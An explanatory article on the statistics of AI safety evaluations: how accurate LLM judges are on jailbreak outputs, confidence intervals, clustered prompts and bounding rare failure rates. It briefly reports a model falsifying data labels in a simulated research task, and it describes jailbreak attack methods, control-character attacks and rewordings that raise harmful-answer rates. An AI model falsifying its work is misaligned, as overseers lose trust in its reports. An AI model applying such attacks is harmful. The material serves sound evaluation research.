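*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) directly tested judges on outputs produced by deliberate attacks. It used 100 harmful requests, four open-weight models and five attack methods, and collected human labels for 6,642 of the resulting outputs. People scored each output from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked. The study then compared these labels with those of four specialised judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark.

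On a subset of 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Accuracy on a balanced set is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so an accuracy of 50% means that J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on outputs from undisguised requests ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on the model. JailJudge also did badly at every threshold, so a different threshold would not have made it reliable.

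These errors changed the ranking of the attacks. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate produced many attempts and counted as successful if the judge flagged any of them, so each additional attempt was another chance for a false alarm. This attack came last after the study multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision (the share of its flags that were correct).

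Multiplying the flagged rate by precision removes false alarms but does not add the harms that the judge missed. For the judge with 90% on both figures, half the flags are correct when the true rate is 10%, so the method gives 18% × 0.5 = 9%. Precision also depends on how common harmful outputs are. It was 50% for the first model in that example and 32% for the second, so evaluators cannot reuse a precision figure from one model or attack for another.

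The study's headline result is limited because another judge, StrongREJECT, first screened every output, and people labelled only those it flagged. The study therefore doesn't measure how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, or how well the four judges would have done on them.

The screening also filled the sample with harmless outputs that one judge had already wrongly flagged. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 100 of 1,000 harmless outputs, and a second judge wrongly flags 50 of those 100 but none of the other 900. The second judge has a specificity of 95% on all the harmless outputs but only 50% on the 100 that people labelled. The paper's reason for screening, to avoid spending its budget on obvious refusals, is reasonable, but it means that "near chance" describes performance on difficult cases, not on everything an attack produces.

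The paper's label figures also contain an error. It reports 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also says that higher harm scores were less common. If the counts are right, people judged 78% of the outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful to be harmless. This may be the study's most useful result, since it doesn't depend on the four other judges or on balancing the sample. It still applies only to these attacks, some of which produced thousands of attempts per request.

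All four judges date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current general-purpose model would do. It still shows that a judge with high agreement on a standard test set can be inaccurate on attack results.

### When judges disagree with each other

Evaluators without human labels sometimes compare several judges instead. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares six models' judgments of GPT-4o-mini's answers on six criteria, including safety, helpfulness and whether the answer was a refusal. On requests about violence and similar dangers, the judges' English safety labels matched 92% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60. On requests about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, they matched 74% of the time, with an alpha of −0.04.

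One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, could account for most of that disagreement. It called most of the regulated answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The six judges form 15 pairs, five of which include Haiku. If Haiku had flagged 79% of the answers and the other judges none, average agreement across the pairs would have been 74%. The near-zero alpha may therefore reflect one judge with a different policy rather than six judges labelling at random.

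Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had the judges label rewritten versions of the same regulated answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety labels for 78% of pairs of versions, with an alpha of 0.34. Some rewrites made the advice more confident or more cautious, which could legitimately change whether it was safe. The study has no human labels, so it measures consistency, not error. But if each answer has one correct label, at least one judge is wrong whenever two disagree. A disagreement rate of 26% therefore implies that the judges' average error rate on the regulated answers was at least 13%.

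Disagreement between judges can also reverse a study's conclusions. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models label whether medical answers advised home treatment, a doctor's visit, or tests and specialists. Cohen's kappa between the judges averaged 0.118. For tests and specialists, two of the judges agreed on 97.6% of answers but had a kappa of 0.000, because both almost never applied that label. For home treatment, the same two agreed on only 31%, because one applied the label to nearly every answer.

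The judges also gave conflicting results on the effect of a patient's writing style. On the same answers, OLMo's labels showed that messages short on detail led to more advice to visit a doctor than detailed ones, while Qwen's labels showed that they led to less. Both differences were statistically significant, and a larger sample would only have made both results look more certain. All three judges were small models with at most 13 billion parameters, so stronger ones might agree more.

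Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree. This would expose conflicts like the one over writing style but would not detect mistakes that all the judges share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously about the outputs for several harmful requests and were still mostly wrong. In Afrasyab's study, all four judges accepted 31 of the 50 human-labelled answers, and the stricter independent clinician rejected 8 of those 31.

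## The uncertainty of a single score

Even if the judge made no mistakes, model A's 12% would be uncertain, because it is based on only 200 prompts and one answer to each. The standard error measures this uncertainty, and a short calculation gives its formula.

### The standard error of a proportion

Score each answer 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, so that the average score is the unsafe rate. If the true rate is p, a score is 1 with probability p, which puts it 1 − p above the average, and 0 with probability 1 − p, which puts it p below. The variance of one score is the average squared distance:

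p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging N independent scores divides the variance by N, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

The true rate is unknown, so evaluators calculate the standard error from the observed rate. For model A, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% interval of 7.5% to 16.5% extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. This multiple comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

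Error bars in charts often extend only one standard error each way, which for model A would be 9.7% to 14.3%. Arawjo (2026) explains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that a bar of that length contains the true value only about 68% of the time, and that many AI companies don't label which kind of bar they use.

### One unsafe answer in 20

The simple formula is unreliable when there are few answers or few failures. Suppose a model gives 1 unsafe answer in 20. The observed rate is 5%, the standard error is 4.9 points, and the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low. A model with a true rate of 20% would give at most one unsafe answer in 20 about 7% of the time, so the result does not rule out 20%.

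The trouble comes from calculating the standard error at the observed rate. If the true rate were 20%, the standard error would be 8.9 points, and an observed 5% would be only 1.7 standard errors away. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, makes this check for every possible true rate p. It keeps those for which the observed rate r is close enough:

(r − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / N

Solving this quadratic inequality for p gives the two ends of the interval, with z = 1.96:

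(r + z²/(2N) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/N + z²/(4N²))) / (1 + z²/N)

For 1 unsafe answer in 20, the Wilson interval is 0.9% to 23.6%. Its centre, 12.3%, is roughly the unsafe rate after adding two unsafe and two safe answers to the data. Four extra answers have much less effect in a larger test, so Model A's Wilson interval, 8.2% to 17.2%, is less than a percentage point higher than the simple interval.

With 200 answers, the simple interval still extends below zero if the model gives one, two or three unsafe answers. With no unsafe answers, it shrinks to a single point at 0%.

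### How often standard intervals miss

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well different intervals work on small evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

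Even with 100 items, the standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. Bootstrap intervals also missed too often. A bootstrap draws new samples from the existing results, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages to set the interval. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one stayed close to their stated coverage at every sample size. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage, was wider than necessary.

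Unsafe rates are usually low, and at low rates the standard interval does worse than these averages suggest. With 100 answers and a true rate of 5%, the binomial distribution gives a coverage of 88% for the standard interval and 97% for Wilson's. When the standard interval misses the true rate, it is nearly always too low, which makes the model look safer than it is. If the model gives two unsafe answers, for example, the interval ends at 4.7%.

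Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian credible interval, which starts from the assumption that every rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. After u unsafe and s safe answers, the probabilities of the possible rates follow a Beta(1 + u, 1 + s) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. For 1 unsafe answer in 20, it runs from 1.2% to 23.8%, close to Wilson's. Unlike a confidence interval, the credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the starting assumption.

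Critics usually object to the prior, or starting assumption, because it treats a 90% unsafe rate as being as likely as a 10% one, which few people believe. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models whose true rates clustered around particular values, including some near 17%. The Bayesian intervals were wider than necessary when there were few items, but the excess width shrank quickly as the data grew. For a safety claim, an interval that is too wide is less harmful than one that is too narrow.

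Bowyer and colleagues accept that standard intervals work well on benchmarks with thousands of items. They don't name a minimum size, because it depends on the case, and they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse on large tests. Later simulations support their case against standard intervals on small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail score on 15 to 100 items and advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100. An evaluator with model A's 200 answers loses nothing by using Wilson, but at that size the choice of formula matters much less than whether the answers are independent.

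### When prompts come in clusters

Benchmark authors often write a few basic requests and then vary the wording. Suppose model A's 200 prompts are 40 requests, each worded five ways. If the model answers one wording unsafely, it will probably answer others unsafely too, so each extra wording adds less information than a new request would.

The within-cluster correlation measures this resemblance. At 0, paraphrases of the same template behave like unrelated prompts, and at 1 they all get the same result. At 0.5, if one paraphrase gets an unsafe answer, the chance that another does too rises from 12% to 56%.

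Each answer now has four siblings whose scores tend to err in the same direction, and each sibling adds half as much variance as the answer itself. The variance of the average therefore grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (cluster size − 1) × correlation = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3

The 200 prompts give as much information as about 67 independent ones (200/3). The standard error rises from 2.3 to 4.0 points, and the simple 95% interval widens to about 4% to 20%. If the correlation were 1, the prompts would give only as much information as 40 independent ones, one for each template.

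*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the paper behind Anthropic's article on the "question universe", brought the standard correction for clusters into AI evaluation from the social sciences. The correction uses the results themselves rather than an assumed correlation. For each cluster, the evaluator adds up the differences between the scores and the overall average, then squares the total. The clustered standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by N.

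Suppose model A answers unsafely on all five wordings of two templates, three wordings of another two, two wordings of one, and one wording of six. That makes 24 unsafe answers, an average of 0.6 for each of the 40 templates. A template with five unsafe answers contributes (5 − 0.6)² = 19.4 to the sum, and a template with none contributes 0.36. The sum over all templates is 63.6, and √63.6 / 200 is again 4.0 points. The two templates that always fail account for well over half of the sum.

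Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three reading and mathematics tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has each problem in several languages. The last column converts his ratios into an equivalent number of independent questions.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Standard error ignoring clusters | Clustered standard error | Worth in independent questions |
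|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but is equivalent to far fewer independent questions, partly because it has about 16 questions per passage instead of three or four. MGSM's figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. With that correlation, model A's 200 prompts would be equivalent to 94 independent prompts.

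Safety tests have clusters too, although their authors may not mark them. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) looked for these clusters by converting each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping prompts with similar lists. They tested two small models on four sets of attacks from garak, a tool that probes language models for security weaknesses. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. These factors assume that all prompts in a group have the same failure rate, so for model A the method would count 40 templates rather than 67 independent prompts.

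Grouping also changed the rates, because Llewellyn and colleagues gave each group equal weight. On attacks that use hidden control characters, the two models' average success rates went from 31% and 21% to 26% and 24%, because most of the gap had come from a few large groups of near-duplicates.

Miller's correction needs a reasonable number of clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that missed the true value too often when data were scarce. Only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate, varying around an overall rate, had the right coverage at every size. The simulated data came from this model, which favours it, but it also did well when Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of the overall rates.

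An evaluator who prefers a bootstrap has to resample whole clusters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this for data in which each person wrote several texts. The method draws people at random and keeps all of their texts. A hierarchical version also resamples the texts of each person drawn, which gives more conservative intervals.

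### More prompts or more runs?

Repeated answers to the same prompt form a cluster as well. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of items and a part that comes from the model's varying answers to one item. With R runs on each of N items:

variance of the score = (variance between items + variance within items / R) / N

Suppose that model A always answers 16 of its 200 prompts unsafely, answers another 16 unsafely half the time, and never answers the other 168 unsafely. The expected unsafe rate is (16 + 8) / 200 = 12%. Only the 16 unpredictable prompts vary between runs, each with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the average variance within items is 16 × 0.25 / 200 = 0.02. The total variance of item scores in a single run is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106, which leaves 0.086 between items.

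Running each of the 200 prompts ten times would cut the within-item part of the variance from 0.02 to 0.002, but the standard error would fall only from 2.3 to 2.1 points. Collecting one answer to each of 2,000 different prompts would reduce it to 0.7. An evaluator who treated the ten runs on 200 prompts as 2,000 independent answers would also report 0.7, a third of the correct 2.1.

Extra runs help more when the model's answers are less predictable. Miller gives the example of a test where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, which makes the within-item variance twice the between-item variance. Two runs then reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

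Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove run-to-run variation. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single word. At temperature zero it always picks the likelier word, so it gets each question right on every run or wrong on every run. The variance within items disappears, but the variance between items triples. The total variance for a single run therefore stays the same, and further runs can no longer reduce it. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score itself. A prompt that gets an unsafe answer on 30% of ordinary runs might never get one at temperature zero.

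A model's safety results can change when the same test is repeated. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using four temperatures. An AI judge labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. In the five runs at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, and at a temperature of 1, 13% to 24% did. The judge alone caused some of these changes, including at least 9 of the 81 for one model at temperature zero.

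Larsen concludes that one answer per prompt is not enough for a reliable safety assessment. This is true when judging a particular request. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, a single answer's label matched the verdict from repeated sampling only 90.3% of the time. The overall unsafe rate is much steadier, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the 23.6% of requests on which Llama changed label at that temperature each had an independent 50% chance of being labelled unsafe on each run, and the rest never varied, the run-to-run standard error of its unsafe rate would be only 0.8 points.

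Unstable requests also tend to concern the same topics. In Larsen's closer look at Llama, 89% of the 112 requests about copyright had fewer than 16 of their 20 labels in agreement, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A developer worried about copyright should therefore run those requests more times. Repeated runs are also the only way to find a prompt that fails once in 50 attempts.

### The fixed test and the wider population

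Whether the interval should include the variation between items depends on what the score describes. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions similar to them.

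For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed and only the model's answers vary. For generalized accuracy, the questions are also a matter of chance, because another selection would have been easier or harder. The interval for generalized accuracy is therefore wider. The same distinction applies to unsafe rates. With the invented split of model A's prompts and an average rate of 12%, the 95% intervals are:

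| | The same 200 prompts | All similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 10.0% to 14.0% | 7.5% to 16.5% |
| Ten runs | 11.4% to 12.6% | 7.9% to 16.1% |

The usual formula gives the interval at the top right. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, it is valid for generalized accuracy but makes intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide. Two models can also differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions. An evaluator needs at least two runs per prompt to calculate the narrower interval, because one run cannot show how much the answers vary.

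The narrower intervals can mislead readers who take them for the wider kind. Llewellyn and colleagues report 24% to 28% for the first model's failures on control-character attacks, while the ordinary interval was 22% to 40%. Although their interval allows for duplicates, it is narrower because it describes the average over the groups they found and leaves out the chance that other attacks would have formed other groups.

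Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. A language model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance for one of difficulty 2. The mixed model treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve and estimates how wide the curve is. Averaging a language model's chances of success over the whole curve gives its generalized accuracy, which also covers difficulties that no question in the test has.

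Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the mixed model gave about the same generalized accuracies as simple averages but narrower intervals.

The mixed model can also separate variance between questions from variance between runs. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, reading small tables and judging whether arguments are valid. Results differed more from question to question on the tables and more from run to run on the arguments. Extra runs would therefore do more to make the score for arguments precise than the score for tables.

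The narrower intervals depend on the added assumptions, including the shape of the difficulty curve. A bell curve may suit exam questions but fit model A's prompts badly, since 168 of them never fail and 16 always do. NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check such assumptions.

### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *HiBayES*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They also use models with several levels, such as runs within questions and questions within subjects, but they fit them with Bayesian methods and aim particularly at tests with fewer than 20 results per group. They argue that Miller's methods need more data than expensive tests can provide, since a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars.

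HiBayES improves estimates for small groups through partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves small groups further than large ones. Suppose 4 of model A's 10 answers about one hazard are unsafe, compared with 12% of its answers overall. If the rates for the other hazards are similar enough to give the overall rate the weight of 20 extra answers, the estimate becomes (4 + 0.12 × 20) / 30 = 21%. This reduces the risk of overreacting to four unsafe answers that may have occurred by chance. However, if the model is unusually dangerous on that hazard, the pooled estimate will tend to be too low until more data arrive.

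Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate HiBayES on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It estimates an accuracy of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Ordinary 95% intervals would be nearly identical, at about 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues say that ordinary standard errors are much narrower than the HiBayES intervals and would lead to overconfidence, but they are comparing one standard error with a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide by design.

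The methods differ mainly in the overall score. A plain average over all 8,025 questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES estimates overall accuracy at about 66%, midway between the two subject scores, with an interval that covers both. Averaging the two subject scores by hand also gives 66%, so the difference comes from weighting the subjects equally and doesn't require a Bayesian model. The wide interval is harder to calculate by hand, and its width is sensible because little can be inferred about a third subject from two. With only two subjects, the exact width also depends heavily on the prior.

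The advantage should be clearer for agents. UK AISI's research summary *HiBayES* describes results from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, where models often succeeded on every run of a task or on none. Most of the variance is therefore between tasks, so repeated runs add little information, and an ordinary binomial model fits badly because it treats tasks as alike. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a 2026 paper on agents that operate computer programs, likewise warns that bootstrapping only the runs greatly understates uncertainty because it omits differences in difficulty between scenarios.

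*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares HiBayES with simpler methods. When the amount of data changed, HiBayES estimates of how much extra reasoning helped an agent moved only a quarter as much as those from a cluster bootstrap. This is useful evidence that the estimates are stable, but not that they are accurate, because partial pooling and priors make estimates steadier even when the estimates don't get closer to the truth.

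### Are the prompts a sample of anything?

All the wider intervals treat the prompts as a random sample from a larger population, but nobody drew them that way, and no list of all harmful requests exists to draw from. Benchmark authors write prompts that occur to them, copy older benchmarks and keep the cases that current models handle badly. Miller himself calls the population "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". One objection is that without a random draw, it makes no sense to ask what another draw would have given, so the standard error has no clear meaning.

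The objection does not matter for claims about the fixed test, because the interval of 10% to 14% for model A's 200 prompts depends only on random variation in the model's answers.

For wider claims, the best reply is to treat the process that produced the prompts as repeatable. MLCommons bought AILuminate's prompts from three suppliers and could order another set with the same instructions. The wider interval then estimates how much the score would change with a new set. Anyone who cites 12% as a fact about model A, rather than about its responses to the 200 prompts, is already generalising from those prompts, so leaving out the interval does not avoid the assumption.

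This reply supports conclusions only about prompts made in the same way, not about the requests that real users or attackers will send next year. If the prompts omit a kind of attack, no formula can correct for the omission. Llewellyn and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that their method does not need exhaustive or balanced coverage of tasks. The method can reduce the weight of attacks that appear too often, but it cannot estimate the success of attacks that are missing.

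Accounting for how the prompts were written can also widen the interval. If each of AILuminate's suppliers has its own habits, the 12,000 prompts fall into three large clusters. Another set from the same suppliers might give almost the same score, but a set from three new suppliers might give a different one. A standard error that treats the 12,000 prompts as independent would not include this variation between suppliers.

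## What a test with no failures shows

Suppose the developer trains a third model, C, which gives no unsafe answers to the same 200 prompts. Its observed rate is 0%, but its true rate may be higher, because it could still give unsafe answers to some prompts in another set of 200.

### The rule of three

If the true unsafe rate is p, model C answers one prompt safely with probability 1 − p and N independent prompts safely with probability (1 − p)^N. With 200 prompts, a model with a true rate of 3% would get a clean result only 0.2% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.5% would get it 37% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%:

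(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / N

Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons, some of whom were claiming that no patient had died in their series of operations. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 cases.

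Model C's bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. Its clean result is therefore compatible with up to 15,000 unsafe answers per million requests like the test prompts. To lower the bound to 10 per million, the developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

Some evaluators use a two-sided interval instead, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) do in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. When a test has no failures, the upper end of this interval is about 3.7/N, or 1.8% for model C.

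Small tests often miss failures that larger ones would find. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the evaluation company Apollo Research reports that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task (0.17%). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

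When two models both finish a test with no failures, the test also can't show which is safer. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small model to avoid a particular security mistake in code. In 2,000 runs each, the original and the retrained model typically don't make the mistake at all, so both have the same upper bound on its rate, 0.15%. It took a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that the training had made the mistake rarer.

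*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using an upper bound like this one in later decisions, in an effort to be conservative, can backfire. Suppose an older model failed on 1% of 20,000 prompts. A developer who treated 1.5% as model C's rate would keep the older model, although model C is probably safer. A best guess of model C's rate would be lower than the upper bound, but it depends heavily on the starting assumption. Assuming that all rates were equally likely before the test gives an expected rate of 0.5%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for expressing ignorance, gives 0.25%.

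### How far a clean result moves the odds

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the evidence in a clean result by comparing two possible failure rates, one half as large as the other. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass a test of 520 prompts without a failure 59.4% of the time (0.999^520), and one with a rate of 0.05% would do so 77.1% of the time (0.9995^520). The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.77.

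By Bayes' rule, the clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by this factor. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would start with odds of 1 to 1 and end with 0.77 to 1. The probability of the higher rate would fall from 50% to 44%, so the test would have changed very little. In general:

factor = ((1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate))^N

When comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, each safe answer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995. A factor of 1 would mean no evidence, and this one is so close to 1 that it takes 138 safe answers to halve the odds and 458 to cut them to a tenth. Rarer harms need more answers. Halving the odds takes 1,386 safe answers when the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and 13,862 when they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

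520 safe answers are weak evidence against a 0.1% failure rate, even when the alternative is a model that never fails, which is easier to tell apart from a 0.1% rate than a model with half that rate. In that easier comparison, the answers multiply the odds of the 0.1% rate by 0.59.

How strong the evidence should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, Kaur's rule is to release the model only if the odds that it has the higher failure rate fall to 1 to 100. That takes 915 safe answers if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

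Kaur then assumes that no developer can run more than 100,000 independent trials. At that limit, a clean result can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur claims that larger benchmarks would be the wrong remedy for a harm this rare, but not that any particular harm is this rare. The limit depends on budget, though. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected over 3 million answers from each of five small models, although these were repeated answers to only 313 requests.

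### When one failure tells more than a clean result

A single failure among the 520 answers would also change the odds. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt as a model with a rate of 0.05%, but 0.77 times as likely to pass the other 519. The factor for one failure is therefore 2 × 0.77 = 1.54 in favor of the higher rate. The table gives both factors for other rates.

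| Higher rate (the lower is half of it) | Failures expected at the higher rate | Factor for no failures | Factor for one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.005 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

When a harm is rare, a test with no failures barely changes the odds between the two rates, while one failure almost doubles them. One failure is the stronger evidence when the higher rate is below about 0.69/N, the point at which both results move the odds equally far in opposite directions. That threshold is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.35% for model C's 200 prompts.

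Above that rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, and Kaur presents this as a defence of benchmarks. When the higher rate is 1%, a clean result is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale. But both results then favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate should have failed about five times. With 520 prompts, a single failure both counts against the model and is weaker evidence than a clean result only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Above that range, a single failure also counts in the model's favour.

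The table also applies only to claims about how often a model fails. One confirmed failure disproves the claim that a model cannot produce a certain harm, but no number of safe answers can prove it.

### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used evaluation suites. Only the number of prompts comes from each suite, and the harm rates are assumptions. The table covers five of the eight suites. It shows the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures, and the chance that a model with a given failure rate would pass without any.

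| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound | Chance of passing at 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

A model that fails on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the same standard requires 2,995 prompts, which none of the suites has. Detecting an improvement is harder still. If a new model halved the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, even the largest suite would have only a 59% chance of detecting the change.

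The audit checks sample sizes, not quality. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, so a clean result on either would not mean that the model had resisted harmful requests. Kaur acknowledges both differences but includes the suites because developers cite them to support the same kind of safety claim.

### What the calculations assume

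All these figures are calculated as if the trials were independent. If model C's 200 prompts are 40 requests in five wordings each, they may provide only as much information as 40 independent trials, which would raise its upper bound to about 7%. A test with no failures can't reveal this problem, because the usual correction for clusters relies on differences between scores, and here every score is zero. The developer would have to estimate the correlation between wordings from another model that failed some prompts.

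Reports don't always make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not publish how many of them were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a failure rate per prompt but not per answer, which would better reflect what users see.

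A prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one when sampled again. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of the 313 requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests had at least one harmful answer. With that many samples, a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would produce a false alarm for 63% of requests. But the judge they used flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the 74%.

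The result also depends on the sampling settings. Nazeri and colleagues repeatedly sent one prompt to a model and found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7, but four at 1.0.

The scoring rule also has to stay fixed, because it determines which answers count as failures. If the judge catches only half of the unsafe answers, model C's upper bound doubles to 3%. A rule that also counts milder failures gives the evaluator more data for comparing models. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level. The upper bound for each model is about one in 18,000, so these results don't show which model is safer. At the next level down, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. These counts help compare the models, but they would predict the most severe failures only if the two kinds of failure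 are correlated.

The most doubtful assumption is that the test prompts resemble real use, because the rule of three sets no limit on failures of a kind that the test leaves out. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user requests. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the benchmarks imitate people seeking harmful help and most users aren't seeking it. Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare with the benchmarks.

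Small changes in wording can matter as much as the topic. Angell and colleagues had an AI model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite. A test that found no failures with the original wording would not have revealed this difference.

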